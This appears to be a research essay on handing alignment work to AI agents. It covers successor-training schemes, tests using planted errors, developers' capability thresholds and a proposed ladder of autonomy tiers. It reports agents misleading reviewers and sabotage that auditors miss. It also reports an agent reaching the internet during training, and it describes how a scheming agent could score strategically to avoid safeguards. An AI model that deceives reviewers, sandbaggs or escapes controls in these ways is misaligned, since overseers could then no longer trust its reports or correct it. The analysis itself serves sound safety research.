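When an agent finds a way to stop a model from flattering people, humans have still designed the experiments and the rule for accepting a method. The whole procedure (search until something passes these experiments, then use it) is therefore a human-written way to produce an aligned model, even though the agent seems to have written the alignment method. Irving and colleagues describe this as the automated scheme collapsing into a human-written one with a very complicated step in the middle.

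A laboratory that would require a safety case for a method that humans wrote should also require one for a method that an AI agent found. The case has to explain why a model that passes the experiments is safe, given how hard the agent searched for something that would pass. Suppose one bad method in 1,000 passes the tests by luck. A person who tries five bad methods has about a 0.5 percent chance of being fooled. An agent that tries 10,000 bad methods will find about ten that pass.

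A laboratory might restrict the agent's search so that its tests stay trustworthy, but it would have to defend the claim that this works, as with any other claim about a procedure humans designed. It could instead have people check the agent's reasoning as well as its results. This avoids the collapse, but reviewers would again have to make the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues expect them to get wrong.

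One reader who discussed the argument put it more generally. People can learn about a process by reading its description or by watching what it produces, but if they watch, they need a reason to think the results establish what they want to know. Sometimes the reason is trivial. Anyone can see that a program has put a list in order, but no single conversation shows as directly that a model is honest.

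Irving and colleagues don't oppose automation, and they accept that a collapsed scheme might still make research much faster. They argue persuasively for how much justification an automated method needs, but don't settle whether laboratories can provide it. On a ladder of increasing autonomy, this means a laboratory has to justify its tests just as fully even when an agent has a long record of finding methods that pass them.

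### Teaching an AI to know better than its teachers

Clymer's plan for handing safety work to AI relies on agents building their own successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, asked Clymer how humans would get to an AI whose arguments they have good reason to trust if they can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones.

Yudkowsky imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wants an AI that will honestly say whether the foundation's own forecasts about AI are groundless. The foundation can train the AI only on material the foundation has produced. Whenever it runs an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who assures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those verdicts will learn to write reassuring essays.

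He said his own institute would have the same problem. In his view, training works well when people can recognise a solution, but here it would favour answers that exploit the judges' flaws. He later clarified that he wanted to know the plan and wasn't claiming the task was impossible.

Clymer answered with a deliberately concrete scheme. The developer trains an AI to imitate Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of that AI together build and check one that imitates him working for six months, and so on. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. Each AI has to judge a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so a sudden change for the worse would be surprising unless the successor had been faking good behaviour. Clymer thinks detecting such faking is the main problem humans have to solve.

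Small steps could still add up to a large error. Clymer replies that a good imitation would look for errors and correct them. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but can fall out after a large one. Here is a simple way to write the idea down:

error after a handover = (share left uncorrected × current error) + new error

Suppose each handover adds one unit of error. If each agent corrects half the error it inherits, the total stays below two units however many handovers there are. If agents correct nothing, the total reaches seven units after seven handovers and keeps growing.

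Yudkowsky objects that an agent can fix a mistake only if it can recognise it as one. If the first agent learned from people who all made the same mistake, it will probably regard that mistake as good judgement and pass it on unchanged. Clymer says he doesn't know whether the picture of the bowl holds in practice, but he thinks AIs could investigate it as well as human researchers could.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the scheme clearly wouldn't work in general, because some problems require one long chain of thought. Several people working for three months each can't always do what one person does in six. If they work in sequence, each has to pass on everything that matters in limited notes. Dividing the work finely enough would avoid this problem, but a system of safe parts isn't necessarily safe as a whole. Wentworth added that the organisation Ought had tried roughly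 this experiment years before and that it hadn't worked at all.

Clymer conceded that the example was probably very suboptimal and said he had used it only to illustrate how safety might survive several handovers. He instead expects developers to train capable agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them with some human oversight on tasks that are harder to check. Wentworth replied that this amounted to hoping that success on easily checked tasks generalises to judging whether the next AI is safe.

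Clymer accepted that as roughly right, but clarified that he would train agents to change their minds as reasonable people do when they see new evidence, rather than to repeat humans' current opinions. If the agents did this well, a long period of work should take them about as far as it would take humans.

This answer is better than the first because people may be able to recognise good habits of reasoning even when they can't recognise the right conclusion. For instance, they could give an agent a result that undermines its favourite theory and see whether it becomes less confident by a sensible amount. But this only works with evidence they understand themselves, and judges with a shared bias will find some kinds of stubbornness reasonable.

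Clymer's argument also assumes that an agent that isn't faking will behave as well on the real task as in similar tests. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a kind and well-behaved musician might run an economy badly even if the kindness was sincere. Clymer answered that developers would have to establish the agent's skill separately. That is fair, but for conceptual research it again raises the question of how anyone would measure that skill.

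Finally, Clymer's argument requires agents that fail in different ways, so that some can notice when others go wrong. Two agents' failures must be no more closely correlated than a human's and an agent's. Copies of one model almost certainly don't meet this condition, because a bad argument that convinces one copy would probably convince the rest, while a human reader might object. The argument about correlated errors threatens this assumption more directly than any of Clymer's others.

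### The basin of good deference

Redwood Research's proposal contains a related but more complicated idea. Greenblatt hopes there is a *basin of good deference*, a level of alignment, wisdom and competence from which AIs would reliably make their successors better in all three respects. If such a basin exists, the first AIs that a laboratory trusts don't have to be perfect, as long as they start inside it.

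The idea builds on an older one, that an AI that accepts correction well enough would help people make it accept correction even better. Greenblatt adds that a well-meaning AI could still make a catastrophic strategic mistake, such as making AIs more capable faster than it learns to align them.

Greenblatt calls the extra work needed to stay in the basin the *deference-goodness tax*. If building a more capable AI takes 100 units of research effort, and keeping it aligned and wise enough takes another 50, the tax is 50 percent. It could be close to zero if someone finds a solution that keeps working as AI improves, or it could be 1,000 percent. If the tax is too high, a laboratory in a race can't spare the effort, even if its AIs can identify what needs to be done.

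Greenblatt puts the chance that such AIs would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90 percent, given a good start and a lead of about a month over less careful rivals. That figure is much less comforting than it sounds because it assumes a good start, and the argument of Bowkis and colleagues is about whether the laboratory gets one and whether it would know. Greenblatt recognises that the AIs' main job would be to make further deference go well, which is itself an open-ended task that nobody can check effectively, and that even the AIs might not know how much effort it needs.

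As with his behavioural tests, he assumes the laboratory has already dealt with scheming. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, though he calls the situation unclear. He thinks it is more likely to be very hard to reach than to be missing. If there is no basin, he would limit deference to other tasks and look for a way forward that doesn't depend on each AI improving the next.

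Clymer and Greenblatt both rely on an agent that corrects more error than it introduces, on work where people can't measure either. A long record of checkable work shows that the agent is competent, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent's judgement is good enough to improve itself.

### Tests that could settle it

Researchers can test whether reliability carries over by using tasks that are hard for the person judging but have an answer that someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose several, and Carlsmith suggests similar ones.

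The simplest test uses tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. A laboratory might ask physicists who don't know string theory to judge an agent's answers about it, with and without help from other AIs, and have string theorists mark the results. If the non-experts are right 55 percent of the time alone and 85 percent with help, the help is useful. If they become more confident but no more accurate, the laboratory should worry about using the same kind of help for safety assessments. This test can't detect mistakes that the experts share, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

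Another approach uses research that people finished after the model's training data ends, so the agent can't have memorised the outcome. The laboratory gives the agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a real project, then compares what the agent does next with what the human researchers did.

Little research of this kind is available for the newest models, because their training data ends only months ago. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some of the experiments on weaker models with earlier cutoffs, for which years of later results may exist. The laboratory would then have to assume that what it learns about how an old model generalises also applies to a new one. The human result could also be wrong, so the best projects to use are those whose results later work has confirmed.

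A third method is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team look for them with the help of other agents. Carlsmith proposes doing the same with subtly bad philosophical arguments, which would bring the test closer to conceptual work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a blind version, in which safety researchers receive faulty AI outputs without knowing it, though its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. A blind test would resemble ordinary review more closely than the exercise by Shenoy and colleagues, in which auditors did poorly even though they knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

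Two studies from November 2026 give early results for AI reviewers. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so different reviewers do miss partly different errors. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had removed information from a paper.

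That detail matters more than the total because a misleading safety assessment may contain no false statements. It may instead lack the experiment that would have changed the conclusion, or fail to mention that ten papers share an assumption. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and combining many reviewers probably produces a lot of them. It's unclear how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

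*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test with 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. One reviewer, a version of GPT-5.5 with a structured procedure, caught 81 percent of the errors in machine learning but 61 percent in astrophysics. Another system, Skepthical, caught 77 percent in machine learning and 71 percent in astrophysics. Two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3 percent of the errors in that field.

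The errors may not have been equally hard to catch in the two fields, so the drop from 81 to 61 percent doesn't prove that reliability failed to carry over. But it does show that a laboratory shouldn't apply a catch rate from one field to another without testing, even when people can check the errors. Judgements about scheming probably differ more from machine-learning papers than astrophysics papers do.

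Both studies planted errors inside individual papers, so neither tested the problem of combining findings from several papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of events that depend on one another. A laboratory could build many collections of ten papers, knowing whether the model in each collection is safe and how often the shared assumption is false. It could then ask an agent for the probability that each model is safe.

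With the earlier numbers, if half of all models were safe, about 19 of every 100 collections with ten favourable papers would describe an unsafe model. An agent that ignored the shared assumption would be almost certain that all 100 models were safe, so the test would quickly expose its mistake. The test would be harder if the papers didn't mention the assumption and the agent had to find it.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would be the first agent's score. People could then read all of the new studies. But a faithful summary of a hundred papers that share a mistake would repeat the mistake, so researchers would have to plant shared errors in the original papers and check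 whether they reappear in the new studies.

A bad result on any of these tests would be a strong reason to keep an agent away from safety assessments, because the agent would have failed an easier version of the job. A good result would justify more trust on tasks similar to those in the test. The laboratory would still have to argue that judging whether a new model is scheming is similar enough, which no test with a known answer can establish.

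## How do the tiers relate to developers' capability thresholds for automating AI research?

An agent that does well enough in research tests to justify giving it more autonomy has also shown that it is good at AI research, and AI developers already have rules for such models. The best-known rules are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards.

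When a model crosses a capability threshold, it has become capable enough to be dangerous, so the developer adds security and monitoring. The developer instead relaxes some restrictions when an agent earns a higher tier by showing enough skill and good conduct. A model can cross a threshold on the day it finishes training, before it has done any real work and whether or not anyone should trust it.

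One result can count towards both a higher tier and a capability threshold. Suppose an agent spends a week on a computing cluster and finds a training method that removes most of a model's flattery. To the people who assign tiers, this shows that the agent can run its own experiments. It also matters to the people responsible for the threshold, because an agent that can improve a training process by itself could probably do the same for a model's coding ability.

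The two groups should also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose both have set their limit at 75 percent, and the agent completes 70 of 100 independent research tasks, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 78 percent. The threshold group should assume 78 percent, because it mainly needs to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, while the tier group should assume 60 percent to avoid trusting an agent that isn't good enough. The agent then gets stricter safeguards and no extra freedom, which seems right given the uncertainty about its ability.

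### What the three frameworks contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026 and still has critical capability levels for machine-learning research and development (R&D). But the wording below comes from version 3.0, which defines critical capability levels as points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer acts.

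| Developer and version | Threshold | Measure | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
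| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | People rely heavily on AI that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge | Whether it is plausible that the AI could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | A public account of the AI's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025), "High" | AI greatly assists OpenAI's researchers | The effect equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
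| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | AI can improve itself recursively, with AI R&D fully automated | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025), **history** | AI accelerates AI development | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
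| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025), **history** | AI automates AI development | AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | As above |
| Anthropic, 3.0 (February 2026), **history** | AI dramatically accelerates AI R&D | Two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one | Replaced by version 3.1 in April |
| Anthropic, 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), **history** | AI R&D-4: AI fully automates entry-level AI research. AI R&D-5: AI dramatically speeds up effective scaling | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Stronger safeguards and, at AI R&D-4, a case that Anthropic has dealt with the main risks from misalignment |

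Anthropic's "double" refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' output. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain. Researchers who wrote twice as much code could still fall far short of that if, for instance, they had to wait for processors to run it.

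OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, a laboratory would meet a twofold standard by cutting that to ten weeks. To meet OpenAI's standard, it would have to cut the time to four weeks and sustain that pace for months. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently, but agents of the same ability could put Anthropic over its threshold and leave OpenAI well short of Critical.

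OpenAI's other route to Critical, the superhuman research scientist, is vaguer. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has never explained how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that OpenAI hasn't defined the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators.

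OpenAI has already had trouble with a vague threshold for hacking. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside experts disagreed about whether the models had crossed the Critical line (Fortune, 2026). One suggested that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Automated research would probably be harder to judge, because there may be no single event to assess.

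The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts machine-learning R&D and misalignment in the same section. This grouping suits automated alignment researchers, since an agent that is good at research is more dangerous if it is also good at hiding what it does. The framework also adds *tracked capability levels*, meant to help the company notice developing risks earlier. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). But the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

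### A promotion can cross a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI differs from the others in the table because it depends partly on how people use a model. Anthropic labels the column "capability or usage threshold". A model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable if people give it more access or rely on it more.

Suppose a laboratory promotes an alignment agent from offline work on small models to editing the next production model's training data and summarising the evidence about whether that model is safe. The agent's abilities haven't changed, but it can now do far more damage. In the near term, Anthropic expects this threshold to apply mainly to AI that companies use internally and that could manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. That description largely fits an automated alignment researcher on a high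 tier.

So a laboratory needs to check its thresholds when a model comes out of training, and again before every promotion that gives the agent more access.

### How close Anthropic is to its own threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the level then in force. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. In September, under the newer wording, Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration it could attribute to AI.

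Later estimates are closer to two. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In November, METR used Anthropic's index of benchmarks to estimate an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the card's because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

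The estimate depends a lot on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks are also mostly tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on real work.

METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic requires a doubling of both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20 percent faster, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

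The cause of the acceleration is less of an obstacle. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, so if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80 percent is well beyond that.

Anthropic therefore hasn't clearly crossed its threshold, but the evidence doesn't show that it is safely below. A cautious reader would use the top of the interval, as in the example of the 100 tasks, and treat the threshold as crossed, but the policy doesn't specify which end to use. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

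Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it might soon reach the threshold, but said it had not identified any current model that had done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. As of December 2026, no developer is known to have announced that a model had fully automated its AI research.

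Anthropic has also kept changing the definition. It clarified the meaning of "double" in April 2026. In July it ruled out another case, in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays the same. For example, if progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI tools keep it at its normal pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

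Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace of progress might never accelerate. That's fair, but the agents in this example are doing half of what drives progress, so a result of "not crossed" is weak evidence of how capable they are. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders will find it hard to rely on a definition that the company revised twice in the six months before the measurements approached it, even if each revision was sensible.

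### What Anthropic no longer promises to do

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with commitments to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic then delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
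- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic then delays until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk.

Suppose a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind Anthropic. Neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic's lead is too small for the first and the rival isn't careful enough for the second. Crossing the threshold would still lead to reports, outside review of any heavily redacted reports, and work on safeguards, but Anthropic would not be committed to a delay. People who worry about an AI race consider this situation the most likely.

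Anthropic responds that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research. It also says it can still pause whenever it sees fit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

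Critics see the rewrite as a serious retreat. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. OpenAI had already loosened its rules in a similar way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

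Anthropic's argument may be right about the race as a whole, but the policy change affects how agents move up the tiers. A laboratory's capability threshold could previously delay an agent's promotion until safeguards were ready, whereas now the promotion rule itself has to require those safeguards.

### Safety cases before training

Safety cases usually concern deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases for frontier training runs applies the idea to training. This makes sense because a model can do harm before it is finished, as OpenAI learned when one of its agents got onto the internet during a training run.

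Under the older rule in OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI requires safeguards for the rest of its development, so the rule takes effect once the model is already dangerous. If OpenAI instead has to complete a safety case before each run, it would need its evidence before it knew what the model could do, which is fairly close to a rule that evidence must come before scope.

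But a developer that has made the case for training a model would still need a separate case, based on what the finished model did, before letting it do research at any tier. Suppose a safety case shows that the training environment has no route to the internet, that a monitor catches 95 percent of planted escape attempts, and that staff can stop the run within ten minutes. This may be enough to start training, but it gives no reason to think the finished model will report its experiments honestly, because that model doesn't exist yet.

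Google DeepMind's version is closer to a rule for tiers. Google DeepMind (2025) says it reviews safety cases before releasing models that have reached a critical level, and is extending this to large-scale internal deployment for its machine-learning R&D levels. A fleet of automated researchers is such a deployment, so the company would have to argue that the fleet was safe before starting it. But the requirement applies only once a model reaches one of these levels, whereas a system of tiers would also cover weaker agents.

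Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, but it can publish its analysis afterwards. Its policy gives it 30 days to publish once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models it has already analysed publicly. Its regular risk reports, which come out every three to six months, must also cover any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An agent could therefore work at a new tier for weeks before outsiders could examine the reasons for granting it that tier.

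Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an analysis. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed. The latter claim rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is weak evidence about a new one. The report's listed limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow.

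Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes legislation Amodei wants that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start to train a frontier model or deploy it internally. Regulators could block either step if the risks were unacceptable. None of the three frameworks gives an outsider that power, but the legislation would still apply to whole models rather than to particular kinds of work.

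### When an agent qualifies and triggers at once

Suppose a laboratory lets an alignment agent choose its own experiments on large models only after the agent has found methods that work on failures it has not seen before, the methods have still worked on a bigger model, and the agent has completed 3,000 checked tasks without fabricating a result. The agent meets all three requirements, so the evidence for promotion is good. But it has also shown that it can run a training research programme for weeks with little help, and the laboratory concludes that the agent has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. The safeguards for that threshold will take three months to finish.

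If the laboratory promotes the agent at once, the agent gets access to large models while the security and monitoring are still designed for a weaker agent. Its clean record is evidence that it doesn't fabricate results, but the safeguards are also there to stop outsiders from stealing the model and employees from misusing it, and those risks remain even if the agent is perfectly honest.

If the laboratory holds the alignment agents back, it may slow only safety work, even though the threshold was meant to reduce risk. Suppose the same model is already helping the teams that make AI more capable, and they continue to work at twice their old pace. In three months, those teams make as much progress as they used to make in six, while the alignment agents stay on their old tier.

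The sensible approach is to apply the threshold to the model and the tier to the work. Every use of the model that draws on the dangerous ability, including capability research, has to wait for the new safeguards. Once they are in place, the alignment agent can move up a tier on the evidence it already has, provided that the laboratory has checked the agent under the new restrictions. This approach is expensive because a strong alignment result could temporarily stop a product team's work, so a laboratory racing its competitors will be tempted to decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

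The laboratory should use the same test results to decide whether the model is below the capability threshold and whether the agent qualifies for its tier. Otherwise it can choose a hard test for the first decision and an easy one for the second. A scheming agent would have the same motive, since it would want to look too weak for extra safeguards but strong enough for promotion. It can't do both on a single test unless the score required for the tier is below the threshold. For example, if the tier requires 60 percent and the threshold is 75 percent, the agent can aim for 68 percent.

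Results used for both the tiers and the capability thresholds measure only the agent's ability. The laboratory still needs separate evidence about the agent's conduct, and it should not treat any amount of good conduct as evidence that the agent hasn't crossed a threshold.

The conflict grows near the top of a ladder. One of Anthropic's tests is whether its models could replace its *entire* set of research scientists and research engineers, some of whom presumably work on safety. An agent that could write excellent training code but couldn't judge ambiguous evidence about scheming would fail this test. One able enough for the highest alignment tier would come close to passing it. So the laboratory can expect an agent to qualify for that tier at about the time the strongest safeguards take effect, if they haven't already.

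AI could double the pace of AI progress while agents are still bad at the hardest alignment research, because computing power and good engineering may be enough to produce that speedup. Anthropic's test of the overall pace of progress would detect this, but its test of whether AI can replace researchers would not.

Wider alignment tiers also make it harder to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and may be very good at deceiving people. It recommends setting very high standards of evidence and carefully checking whether AI has manipulated the key evidence. Its August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review can be useful when people have done the main work, but it would be worth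 much less if agents had also produced the experiments. An agent shouldn't be the main source of evidence on whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

### Whether alignment work gets different treatment

Anthropic's policy contains no exemption for a model that does alignment research, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have one. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those that other developers' systems already pose, it has to describe the benefits of continuing, including what it can contribute to safety research. A model that is very useful for alignment would therefore face the same thresholds as any other, but its usefulness could lead Anthropic to decide to go ahead.

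New legal documents give even less guidance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, covers only some cases of internal model use, for risks that come from getting round oversight. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Most automated alignment research happens inside laboratories, so the voluntary frameworks matter more here than the legal ones.

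Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve later ones, but safety work is exempt. This measure, which is outside the frameworks, makes the clearest distinction between the two kinds of work.

There is a good argument for this exemption, since making safety research wait too would not help it keep up with capability research. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. A method that teaches a model honesty with very few examples might also teach it programming with equally few. If the laboratory lets researchers label their own projects, some capability work will be labelled "safety", much of it by honest mistake. It would be better to classify projects by what they produce and who can use it, and to make capability teams wait for the results as well as for the model.

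The same argument doesn't justify an exemption from safeguards against sabotage or theft. For sabotage, alignment research may be more dangerous than work that speeds up training. An agent that makes training faster can waste money or speed up a race, but an agent that works on alignment helps decide what the next model values and whether people believe that model is safe. It may also need versions of a model without the usual restrictions, or details of how the monitoring works. A new model exempted from the wait has had no time to earn a higher tier, so it should start on the lowest one.

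According to UA.News, Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to create new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and may update its policy to preserve human control. Such a rule would limit how far up the tiers any agent could be promoted, however good its record. Anthropic would also have to decide whether an agent that designs a new model's alignment training is helping to create that model, which seems hard to deny.

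## Where might the tiers be drawn, and who would decide each step?

A full ladder would specify what work agents may do at each tier, what access they need and what evidence is required first. None of the published schemes specifies all of this. The table illustrates one way to do so, though no laboratory is known to use it. The tiers are based on kinds of work that alignment researchers already do, and the requirements for 300 and 3,000 clean tasks follow from the rule of three.

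| Tier | Access | Human review | Evidence for entry | Trigger for demotion | Is the evidence published by the end of 2026 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run experiments that humans designed | One offline machine and small models | A person reads all the code and every result | The agent reproduces 30 known results of different kinds and invents none | An invented result, or an attempt to leave the sandbox | Very probably |
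| 2. Improve safety measures that humans chose | An offline cluster and models that nobody uses, but no answers or held-out tests | A monitor compares every plan with the code, and a person reads the best methods | Gains hold on held-out tests, a larger model and an audit; 300 checked runs contain no attempt to mislead a reviewer | One confirmed attempt to mislead a reviewer | For ability, yes; for conduct, no |
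| 3. Propose questions and measures | Larger research models and internal notes, but no power to change a measure after people approve it | Two people, one from outside the project, read every output | Experts who don't know the author rate its proposals as highly as good human ones; its measures expose planted flaws | An approved measure turns out to mislead, or reviewers start to miss more planted errors | No |
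| 4. Run programmes lasting weeks | A large cluster and other agents to direct, but no production models or monitoring code | People read a random tenth of the outputs, and everything that feeds into a safety decision | 3,000 checked outputs on tier 3 without a serious error; the agent obeys its written limits throughout month-long trials | A serious error in the sample, or one deliberately broken limit | No |
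| 5. Write the next model's safety assessment, or direct its training | All the evidence or the training system, but never both | People write their own assessment first, and outsiders examine both | Accurate probabilities on sets of evidence with known answers, and an argument that this accuracy carries over | An important error in an assessment, or any sign of scheming in a related model | No, and no known test would be enough |

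Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 have already done all the engineering in research projects lasting several days, so tier 1 would be easy for them. They would have more trouble with tier 2. Chen and colleagues' agents, which ran on the same model, were capable enough, but in eight of 1,601 runs an agent tried to mislead its reviewer. At that rate, an agent has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without such an attempt.

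A laboratory might think this rule too strict for agents that work offline on models nobody uses. It could reasonably relax the rule on tier 2 if it checks the code rather than relying on the agent's description, but it shouldn't do so on tier 3, where reviewers depend much more on the agent's own account of why a measure is good.

Opus 4.8 would also fail the ability test for tier 3, since Kirgis and colleagues gave it open research questions and expert reviewers rated the resulting papers poorly. The model also ignored written limits, which counts against it for tier 4.

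Another problem with Tier 4 is that sampling catches very little if the reviewers are poor. Suppose an agent produces 200 outputs and four are seriously flawed. A random sample of 20 has about a 34 percent chance of including at least one of the four. But human auditors fully identified only 17 percent of the sabotage that Shenoy and colleagues planted. If reviewers caught flaws at that rate, sampling would have about a 7 percent chance of catching any of the four, and reading all 200 outputs would raise that only to about 53 percent. Ordinary mistakes are probably easier to find than deliberate sabotage, but a laboratory would need to measure this before replacing full review with sampling.

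### The two hardest steps

An agent that moves from tier 3 to tier 4 does the same kind of work, but people read less of it. Its record on tier 3 is therefore direct evidence of how it will perform on tier 4. The move from tier 1 to tier 2 gives the agent new work, but a fixed score soon shows whether the agent can do it.

The step from tier 2 to tier 3 is harder because the agent starts to decide what counts as success. Suppose it proposes to measure flattery by how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. A model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer, even when the user is right. A careful reviewer would notice that but might miss a subtler flaw, and every agent on tier 2 would then train models to exploit it. Reviewers can't tell from an agent's tier 2 record, however long, whether it can avoid proposing flawed measures, because people chose all the measures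 there.

A laboratory could get some evidence by asking the agent to write measures for failures that people already measure well, without showing it the existing measures. The laboratory would then try both sets on models with planted flaws. If the agent's measure of flattery misses five flawed models that the human measure detects, the laboratory finds out before anyone relies on it. The test can't show how well the agent would measure a failure that nobody has measured yet, which is where its help would be most valuable.

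The step from tier 4 to tier 5 is even harder, because a mistake in a safety assessment may be discovered too late to correct, and a laboratory writes too few assessments to build a long record.

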